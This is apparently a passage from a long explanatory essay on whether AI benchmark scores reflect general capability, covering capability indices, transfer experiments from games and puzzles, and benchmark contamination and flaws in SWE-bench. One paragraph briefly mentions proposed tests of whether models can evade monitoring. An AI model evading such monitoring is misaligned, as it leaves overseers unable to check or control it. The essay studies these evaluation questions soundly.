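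Epoch AI compared models' ranks across 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on another almost as well when the two are in different categories as when they are in the same one.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of a wider collection of benchmark scores. The first component explained about half the variance and gave similar positive weights to most of the main benchmarks. Epoch AI filled in the many missing scores using the five most similar models, which may make the data look more consistent than they are.

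The second component was only borderline significant, but it was easy to interpret. Models that scored high on it did well at tasks such as operating a computer and relatively badly at vision and very advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the bottom five were all OpenAI models.

### A common scale for models and benchmarks

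Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned the common factor into a scale. Their method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score, as a fraction of full marks, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(-*a*(*C* - *D*)))

This is essentially the Elo formula, with the benchmark as the model's opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, just as two players with equal ratings should. The formula differs from Elo in its slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 130 should score 27% and a model at 150 should score 73%. With a slope of 0.2, the scores would be 12% and 88%. A steep benchmark separates models near its difficulty well, but it soon becomes too easy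 as models improve.

A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If an old model and a middling one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling model and a new one were both tested on a hard benchmark, the middling model's two results put all three on one scale. This is useful because the best models soon get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, and old models get almost nothing right on a new one.

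The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method to combine 41 benchmarks. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra.

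By design, the formula gives each model a single capability number, whether or not the model has a single underlying ability. A good fit to the scores is some evidence that one number describes them well, but it doesn't explain why.

### Models that improve at everything together

In a school with pupils from five to fifteen, the children with the biggest feet tend to be the best readers, because they are older. Intelligence tests avoid this effect of age by comparing people with others of their own age. A typical sample of language models is more like the whole school, because it mixes small models from a few years ago with the largest new ones.

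This alone could produce a strong common factor. Suppose that three skills are completely unrelated among models released at the same time, but that all three improve steadily from year to year. If the spread in each skill due to release date is twice the spread among models of the same age, the correlation between any two skills across the whole sample is

2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

The first component would then account for 87% of the variance, as in the earlier example, even though among models of the same age, being good at one skill would not help predict being good at another.

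There is good evidence that models' age and size contribute to the correlations between benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that benchmarks covering a long period will show higher correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. In Burnell's sample, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models had higher general scores, though the gains shrank as models grew.

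Developers also learn from one another's methods, train on much of the same public text and try to do well on the same well-known benchmarks. Many models in these samples are closely related. For example, two of the five least Claude-like models in Epoch AI's analysis are the August and November versions of GPT-4o. A sample of several hundred models therefore provides much less independent evidence than a sample of several hundred people.

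If making a model larger improves it at everything, size might be what makes models intelligent, or it could improve many separate skills at once. Age improves both children's vocabulary and their throwing, and nobody concludes that a single ability lies behind both. Researchers could start by comparing models of similar size released within a few months of one another. If a strong common factor remained, size and release date could not fully explain why scores rise and fall together.

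Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want models that can do everything.

Each view has some support in the history of AI. Early language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks, as one would expect in the deep world. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, supports the contingent world. Claudiness also supports it a little, since Anthropic's focus on programming and computer use did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, though Epoch AI doesn't consider this strong evidence.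 Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on a very unusual benchmark also follow the general component, but outsiders seldom know what a developer trained a model on, so they can't easily tell which benchmarks would be unusual for it.

In the contingent world, developers would have to pay for progress on each task separately. Benchmark scores could keep rising together for as long as the money lasted, but we could infer little from them about how a model would perform on a task that nobody had worked on.

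### Adding a chess engine

Among language models, chess scores seem to rise and fall with scores on other benchmarks. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, which starts from Epoch AI's data on 577 models and 50 benchmarks, sums up one of its findings as "chess puzzles are AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This presumably means the same models do well on chess puzzles and on tests of broad reasoning.

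Adding a few chess engines would break the pattern. Suppose 19 language models' scores in chess puzzles, mathematics and programming all correlate at 0.8, and an engine such as Stockfish scores three standard deviations above the models' average in chess and three below it in the other two subjects. Including that engine would lower the correlation between chess and mathematics to 0.24, and including a second one like it would lower the correlation to about zero.

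Adding the first chess engine, on the other hand, raises the correlation between mathematics and programming to 0.86, because the engine is very bad at both. The first component still explains 66% of the variance, but chess has only about half the weight of the other subjects in it. The questions are the same, but the correlations changed because they depend on which systems are tested. A claim that chess puzzles measure general ability therefore needs to specify which systems it applies to.

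Researchers who leave out specialised systems, such as chess engines, can draw conclusions only about systems like the ones they kept. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being very capable in its own field.

This matters more for AI than for people because the population of AI systems changes quickly. People who take an intelligence test next year will have much the same kind of brain as those who took it last year. A new AI system may have an unusual design or heavy training on one subject, and its users may not know. Queen, which combines a chess engine's network with a language model, would be hard to classify as either a chess engine or a language model. The correlations found in last year's models are a good guide to a new one only if its developers built it in much the same way.

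### What the common factor leaves out

Even ordinary language models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra had an overall score of 166 at the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

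Epoch AI later changed its statistical method so it could estimate the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, meaning that it is higher on the common scale. A software company that chose between them based on this figure alone could choose the model that did worse on software benchmarks.

The common factor also doesn't reflect any weakness that all the models share. Extracting it starts with subtracting each benchmark's average, which leaves only the differences between models. If every model's score on a test of counting objects fell by 20 points, all the correlations would stay the same. So the common factor can be strong even if every model in the sample is bad at something that people find easy.

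Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for such weaknesses with 544 questions that most people would find simple. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, an original and its close variants, to test whether a model that gets one right also gets the others.

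The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average fell to 86%. The best model scored 92%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the other models did far worse. For one, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

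Random errors alone would produce some of this fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower score therefore need not mean that the best models have another defect, but it is still the more relevant figure for anyone who wants to automate a task and cannot check every result.

Kelly and colleagues' choice of questions also affects the scores. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to readers. The exam therefore can't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general, and that rate is probably much lower than on these questions. It does show that simple questions that strong models get wrong are not hard to find.

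Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than with text and symbols. We can assume that a good mathematician can count coffee mugs, because people find counting much easier than calculus. That order of difficulty doesn't hold for language models, so their success on tasks people find hard is weaker evidence that they can do the easy ones. Kelly and colleagues use the common term "jagged frontier" for this unevenness.

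The difficulty figures in a capability index have the same limitation. They come entirely from models' results, so a child may be able to pass a benchmark with a high difficulty figure.

### Where one number is still useful

A single index still has advantages. An average over many benchmarks is less affected by the quirks of any one, and it can track progress as individual benchmarks come and go. It may also predict other results better than a single benchmark does. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. According to a reader's notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues' combined scale predicted METR's results better than the typical single benchmark, which explained 62% of the variance. Some benchmarks did better than the combined scale, but each of those had at most 13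 models in common with METR's data, so this could easily be chance.

Benchmark scores are more dependable for ranking models than for measuring how far apart they are. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how fast the price of AI was falling for a given level of quality. In the main estimate, the price roughly halved in a year. Zhu then removed the benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But the estimated rate of decline changed by about two thirds, because the distances between models had changed.

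*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar objection to the ECI, which it compares to IQ. A step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as a step from 115 to 130, because the size of a step depends on assumptions in the statistical model. This affects claims about the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's measure also began rising faster that year, but in October and by 40%. Both results suggest that progress accelerated, but they don't reliably show by how much.

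The best score at any time also may not show which companies are improving. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the trend by company (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when it did so by a similar amount. On this reading, each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, perhaps when it began using reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) on a large scale.

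AI companies have recently begun to discuss using such numbers to set safety limits. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He argued for basing shared safety standards on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit, partly because it does not account for reinforcement learning.

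The table shows some of the evidence, taken from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The index is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and a lower loss means better prediction.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
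| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also argues that a broad index is harder to manipulate than pretraining loss. A developer trying to stay under a limit could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower a score that combines many useful tasks, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. This is a good argument for a broad index, provided the benchmarks cover what customers pay for.

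Kaplan's proposal combines the index with other measures. It keeps loss as an early warning and adds direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, along with measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Two models with the same overall score can differ a good deal in any particular ability, so a developer could not safely skip the monitoring tests because a model's overall score was moderate.

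## Whether training a model on one task improves it at others

Correlations between benchmark scores don't show whether improving one ability would improve others. To find out, researchers can train a model on one kind of task and test it on others, as the chess trials did with schoolchildren. Language models are in some ways better subjects than children, because researchers can copy a model exactly, so that the trained and untrained groups start out identical, and can test each copy on thousands of questions. They can also give another copy equal training on something else, a control that most of the chess trials lacked, though surprisingly few researchers have done this.

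### Two ways to train a model further

A language model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It has learned a lot of mathematics, code and general knowledge, but it often fails to answer questions in the form the user wants. Developers then train it further, mainly in two ways.

One is imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and a program checks the answers. In a common version, the model tries each problem many times, and each attempt gets credit according to how it compares with the rest:

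credit = reward - average reward for that problem

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the model is right in 8 of 32 attempts. Subtracting the average of 0.25 gives each right attempt a score of 0.75 and each wrong one -0.25. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 32 attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of training therefore requires the model to succeed occasionally.

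*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) suggests a useful way to grade transfer from one task to others.

Researchers can test a model trained on abstract puzzles with new puzzles from the same generator, then with puzzles that keep the same rule but change other features, and finally with new families of puzzle or a different benchmark. Success at the early stages is near transfer. An example of far transfer would be getting better at algebra by playing the game Snake.

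### Five experiments

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model only on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. Most other researchers have done the reverse, training models on other tasks and testing them on mathematics. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had models play noughts and crosses, a miniature form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used the arcade game Snake and a task of judging how far an object had turned. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) used four kinds of logic puzzle, training first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) used 100 small games drawn as grids of text symbols.

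The table gives one main result from each, in percentages. The "after" scores all come from reinforcement learning.

| Experiment and model | Training | Untrained test | Before | After | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base | 47,000 mathematics problems | Science, medicine, coding and planning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 after imitating solutions to the same problems |
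| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | Three games, 400 updates of 128 samples | Eight benchmarks, mostly mathematics | 34.0 | 44.5 | 39.7 after imitating 25,000 winning games |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Two games, 36,000 examples of each | Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 50.6 | 47.5 after Snake with random moves marked as correct |
| Maniparambil and colleagues, OLMo3-7B | Four kinds of puzzle | A 2025 mathematics competition (AIME) | 9.4 | 29.6 | None trained on other material |
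| Creus Castanyer and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | 100 games, 100 updates of 1,024 attempts | Reasoning Gym, a set of generated problems | 56.0 | 63.5 | 62.3 after mathematics, 59.0 after coding |

Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for their model's average after training, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.

Every model improved on tests it had not been trained for, often by more than the chess pupils did. But several things other than better reasoning could have raised the scores.

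### Learning how to answer

Much of the gain in the mathematics experiment comes from ACPBench, a test of planning. The base model scored 10.7% on it, and after mathematics training it scored between 65% and 69%, whether it had learned by imitation or by reinforcement. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have improved planning so much, and even less likely to have improved it by about the same amount with every method. Probably the base model often gave answers in a form the grading program couldn't read, and any practice at answering questions fixed this. Without ACPBench, the average still rises from 36.6 to 46.2 with reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5 with imitation.

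ACPBench also distorts the index that Huan and colleagues use to compare models. The index divides a model's average proportional gain on other tests by its average proportional gain in mathematics. One copy, trained to imitate short solutions without extended reasoning, has an index of 741%, as if it had improved seven times as much elsewhere as in mathematics. Without ACPBench, the index falls to about -25%.

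SPIRAL reports a similarly odd result for Pig, a simple dice game. The base model won 0.2% of its games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training on any one of the three other games, it won at least 97.6%. Pig depends heavily on luck, so skill alone can't explain either figure. The base model was presumably failing to make valid moves, and its opponent may have had trouble too.

Scoring the same answers both strictly and leniently can separate gains in formatting from gains in ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used this method and found that a short period of reinforcement learning mainly taught formatting. When training continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy under lenient scoring rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model had also become somewhat better at solving the problems.

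Xie and colleagues have the best evidence that the gains come from more than learning the answer format. They trained one copy of a model on Snake with random moves marked as correct, and another with the right moves marked. Across mathematics, geometry and questions about 3D scenes, the first copy averaged 49.4%, almost the same as the untrained model's 49.1%, while the second reached 62.3%. Practising the form of a game answer therefore achieved very little by itself. The comparison controls for the amount of practice, but leaves open whether training on something other than Snake would have worked just as well.

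Their comparison with MM-Eureka, a model trained on mathematics, is less convincing. The game-trained model averaged 57.1% across two geometry tests, and MM-Eureka averaged 28.4%. But on one of those tests MM-Eureka scored 3.8%, down from 45.6% before its mathematics training, which looks like another formatting failure. On the other test MM-Eureka was slightly ahead, by 53.1% to 51.0%.

### Bringing out what a model already knows

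Training on games might also teach a model to work through problems step by step, and so make better use of the mathematics it learned in pretraining. If so, models that already reason this way should gain less. In SPIRAL, the two Qwen base models gained about 10 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and a DeepSeek model with extensive training in reasoning gained 1.4. Even if the last two gains are real, their small size suggests that these models had already learned most of what they could have learned from the games through ordinary training.

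Liu and colleagues also looked for habits that could carry over to other tasks. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the models' written reasoning, and it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the game records and 71% of the mathematics solutions from late in training. This habit is useful in both poker and algebra, so it is the sort of shared element that Thorndike and Woodworth thought transfer required. But practice at many other tasks might teach it too.

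The puzzle experiment shows more clearly where the gain came from, because it reports the two stages of training separately. On the mathematics competition, imitating a DeepSeek model's puzzle solutions raised the score from 9.4% to 27.0%. Reinforcement learning added only 2.6 points. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the average solution went from 2.8 recognisable reasoning steps to 19.6 after the imitation stage. The model had learned from puzzles to write long solutions and check its work, and it did the same in mathematics. This is transfer, but the puzzles themselves may have mattered very little. The same starting model might have improved just as much by imitating the DeepSeek model's reasoning about law or history.

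Maniparambil and colleagues put more weight on another result. They gave the model 32 attempts at each of 100 very hard problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The share solved rose from 16% to 36% with a version of reinforcement learning that also rewarded unusual solutions. They conclude that training raised the limit of what the model could do. But if a model has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

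1 - (1 - *p*)^32

A problem the model solves in 1% of attempts has only about a 27% chance of counting as solved. The model's success rate on a single attempt rose only from 1.5% to 3.2%. The researchers also chose the version of the model from the point in training where it did best at mathematics, which makes the result look somewhat better than a fresh test would.

### Training on chess itself

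In chess, pretraining gives models less ability for further training to bring out. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, used reinforcement learning to train three models with three to eight billion parameters on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. When only the best move earned a reward, two of the three failed completely, as one would expect if they rarely found that move. Giving partial credit for reasonable moves worked better, but all three levelled off at solving 25 to 30% of puzzles, while chess networks rated about 1800 solve 66.5%.

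Hwang and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of chess knowledge. Without the extra training, none of the models could correctly write out a position after one to five further moves. Training two of them on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 made their explanations more thorough but did not raise the plateau. The experiment measured only chess, so it doesn't show whether chess training helps with anything else.

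Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, got much further by teaching a model more chess through imitation before reinforcement learning. Their seven-billion-parameter model beat the leading open reasoning models at chess. The version that first learned to name the best move played best, but its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose, so its better chess gives little reason to expect better reasoning on other tasks. Another version, which learned from sequences of several moves, played about as well and its reasoning matched its moves, so it would be the more interesting one to test on mathematics.

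### Equal training on something else

Of these experiments, only GlyphBench comes close to having an active control group. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used the same method and settings to train one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on games, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 coding problems. They then tested all three copies and the original model on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, which covers subjects such as algebra, geometry and graphs.

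The game-trained copy scored 7.4 points higher than the original, but the mathematics-trained copy also gained 6.3 points, so about five sixths of the improvement required no games. The remaining advantage of 1.2 points has a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. If the game-trained copy had been compared only with the original model, all 7.4 points would have seemed to come from the games.

Part of the shared gain probably comes from finishing more answers within the length limit. The original model hit the limit in 22.6% of its answers and the game-trained copy in 6.5%. Training on mathematics or code also reduced the number of unfinished answers. The game-trained copy's answers were about a third shorter on average, so longer reasoning can't explain its improvement.

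The small advantage of games over mathematics also depends on the length limit. With tighter limits the mathematics-trained copy did better, and at an intermediate limit there was no clear difference. The researchers trained each copy only once, and the interval does not account for chance variation between training runs. The training material also differed in variety. Games produce new situations every time, while the mathematics copy practised a fixed set of 100 problems, about 32 times each if its training also lasted 100 updates.

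The benefits disappeared on tasks further from the games. Across seven sets of mathematics competition problems, the score went from 78.6% to 78.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, and on a related set it rose from 8.0% to 8.9%. All three changes could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports some transfer to short reasoning problems, including ones that don't resemble games, but not a general improvement in mathematics or programming.

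### Why models may differ from children

The disappointing results of the chess trials may not apply to language models, because a network uses largely the same parameters for every task, so training on one task can change its behaviour on all the others. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) trained a "teacher" model on a task such as coding, then collected its single-token answers (a token is a word or part of a word) to unrelated prompts. Small models trained only on those answers scored 0.8 to 5.0 points higher on the teacher's task than models trained on the same answers in shuffled order.

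This result shows how widely the effects of training can spread, but it doesn't show that they will be useful. The other models picked up a skill their teacher already had. A model trained on chess has no such teacher for algebra unless its training examples come from a model that is also good at algebra.

Pretraining is the other important difference. A language model has usually read a great deal of mathematics before it starts to play games, so a little training in checking its work can have large effects. A nine-year-old has much less unused mathematical knowledge for chess lessons to bring out. The GlyphBench model also got more practice than any child could in 30 hours of lessons, making more than 100,000 attempts at its games.

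### When training damages other abilities

Because tasks share parameters, training a model on one can also make it worse at others. Huan and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on four tasks that require little reasoning. The imitation column shows results for the copy that learned from long solutions.

| Test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
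| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model had mostly stopped answering in the required form, so not all of the drop reflects lost knowledge. This is still a defect, because the model fails to give users the yes or no they asked for.

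In one example, a resignation email, the researchers compared each trained model's word choices with those the base model would have made. The copy trained by imitation differed in 158 places, often using words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that are more useful in a mathematics solution. The copy trained by reinforcement learning differed in 14. This fits the researchers' explanation that reinforcement learning changes the model less because it uses text the model already tends to write.

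Xie and colleagues found the same contrast with games. Training a model to imitate Snake data lowered its mathematics score from 47.7% to 38.0% and its geometry score from 44.8% to 32.1%, while reinforcement learning on the same game raised both scores. Several models that other researchers had trained for reasoning also lost some general visual ability. One model's average score fell from 72.4% to 67.4%, while the game-trained model stayed at 72.2%.

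Imitation can help, though. It produced most of the gain in the puzzle experiment and about half of the smaller Qwen model's gain in SPIRAL. Reinforcement learning can also do harm. A model playing itself at a game may do better because it moves first, and Liu and colleagues normally adjusted the rewards for this. Without the adjustment, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. In the puzzle experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning made the model about 80% less likely to abandon an approach and go back on hard mathematics problems.

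Hwang and colleagues warn that heavy training on written chess positions can reduce a model's ordinary language to fragments of chess notation. Such a model could have a high chess rating and still be worse at nearly everything else than it was before the training.

### Reading a score on the trained task

The experiments suggest that training on one task does not reliably improve others by a similar amount, so a rise in the trained score may not be a fair sign of wider progress. Huan and colleagues' two copies scored 49.8% and 53.8% in mathematics. Someone comparing only those scores would expect little difference between the copies, but they averaged 21.1% and 53.2% on the four tests in the last table.

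The model that does better on the trained task can even do worse on others. In the puzzle experiment, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 64% across the four kinds of puzzle, and the one also rewarded for unusual solutions averaged 57%. But with 32 attempts at each very hard mathematics problem, the model rewarded for unusual solutions solved 36% and the other solved 29%. The mathematics gap of seven problems in 100 could be partly luck, but it is at least a reason not to choose a model for mathematics by its puzzle score.

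We can still learn more from a language model's score on a task it has practised than from a chess engine's rating, because the practice may have improved related skills. How much we can learn depends on the training method, what the model could do beforehand and how similar the other tasks are. Developers know most of this about their own models and could publish results from before and after each stage of training, including results on tasks they left out of training. Someone who sees only the final score can't tell whether the model's other abilities improved, stayed the same or got worse.

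## What preparation for a test does to its meaning

Developers have strong reasons to raise their models' benchmark scores, because customers, investors and journalists use the scores to compare models. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its usual wording, which is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

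A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose each AI model's score is the sum of its ability and a boost from preparing for the test, and the two are unrelated. If the boosts vary *p* times as much as ability does, the correlation between score and ability is

*r* = 1 / √(1 + *p*²)

When every developer prepares equally, *p* is zero and the score ranks models perfectly. When preparation varies as much as ability, the correlation between score and ability falls to 0.71, and when it varies twice as much, to 0.45. Equal preparation still inflates everyone's scores, so a benchmark can rank models correctly while giving a false idea of how fast they are improving.

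### Four ways to raise a score

Contamination means that test questions or answers are in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because most benchmarks end up on the public web and developers train on much of the web. A model that has memorised an answer can answer correctly without the ability the question was meant to test. If a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions and has memorised the answers to a random quarter of them, it will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 70%.

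A developer can keep the test out of the training data and still train on thousands of close copies. The model then learns a real skill, but a narrower one than the benchmark's name suggests. KinGPT, the tiny network trained on chess puzzles, is an example. A search for leaked questions would have found nothing wrong with its score.

Choosing the best of many runs raises the score without changing the model. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each of 100 questions right. Luck alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so a developer who runs the test 20 times and publishes the best result will report about 79% on average. Testing 20 equally good versions of a model and releasing the top scorer has the same effect. Zeng, Wang and colleagues did something milder in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, which reports results on a set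 of puzzle games. When a model scored below 80 on a game, they ran a second model on it and kept the better score. They disclose this rule, but it gives the hardest games a second chance at a high score.

Developers can also tailor the test setup to the benchmark. If the old setup made a model lose marks for formatting its answers wrongly, fixing that makes the score a better measure of ability. But if the new setup tells the model how to approach the problem, it supplies some of the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, so the higher score, though real, describes the model and the setup together.

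### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Its 2,294 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report of a fault and the code as it stood before programmers fixed it, and has to fix the fault itself. The model isn't given the tests that grade its work. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

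Problems from real work seem a more convincing test of programming than puzzles, but many in the original SWE-bench were unclear or had unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company tried to fix this by having engineers review 1,699 problems, with three people reviewing each. In August 2024, OpenAI published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, and scores on it became a standard part of new model announcements.

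In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description did not specify. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description, so a correct repair with any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One of these problems came from a change that had fixed three separate faults, and the tests cover all three, although the description mentions only one.

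OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only` in the web framework Django. The description did not call for it, but GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that Django had added such an option around version 4.1. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the answers to every problem and had it question three models to see what they remembered. Given only a problem's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the repair. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 gave the exact condition that programmers had added to fix another fault. Another model checked the strongest examples in case GPT-5 had given the answers away.

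These examples show that all three models had seen some of the problems or solutions, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much this raised their scores. Some cases are also ambiguous. A programmer who knows Django well might remember `edit_only` too, and knowing a popular framework is part of being good at the job. But in this case the knowledge helped GPT-5.2 guess what the hidden tests required, which is not much use to someone who only needs the bug fixed.

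Later scores make the contamination harder to dismiss. If nobody could solve those 82 problems from their descriptions, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 97% as of September 2026. With only 15 failures, Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have memorized the repairs, or become good at predicting what a project's programmers would have written. The reviewers may also have judged some solvable problems impossible. Whatever the combination of causes, the difference between 84% and 97% is poor evidence of better programming.

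The test setup also affects scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a major upgrade to its setup in February 2026 raised models' scores significantly. Epoch AI also deletes each project's later history before a test, because a model could otherwise look up the human repair. Even a clean score would cover a limited range of work. Brand and Denain's review for Epoch AI describes the problems as simple bug fixes in familiar projects. Whether maintainers would accept a repair that passes the tests is a separate question, which METR put to them directly in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

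OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. Contamination was rarer this time, and no model could recite a complete repair. But some tests rejected correct repairs and others accepted incomplete ones, so we can't tell whether the published scores are too high or too low.

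### Chollet's answer to chess

Keeping questions secret and fixing unfair tests doesn't solve the problem that chess raised. Deep Blue never saw its games against Kasparov in advance, and the rules of chess are fair. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that the mistake was to measure skill at all. A developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task through built-in knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or through practice, as AlphaZero's did. We can learn more from a person's chess skill because nobody is born knowing the game and people have limited time to practice.

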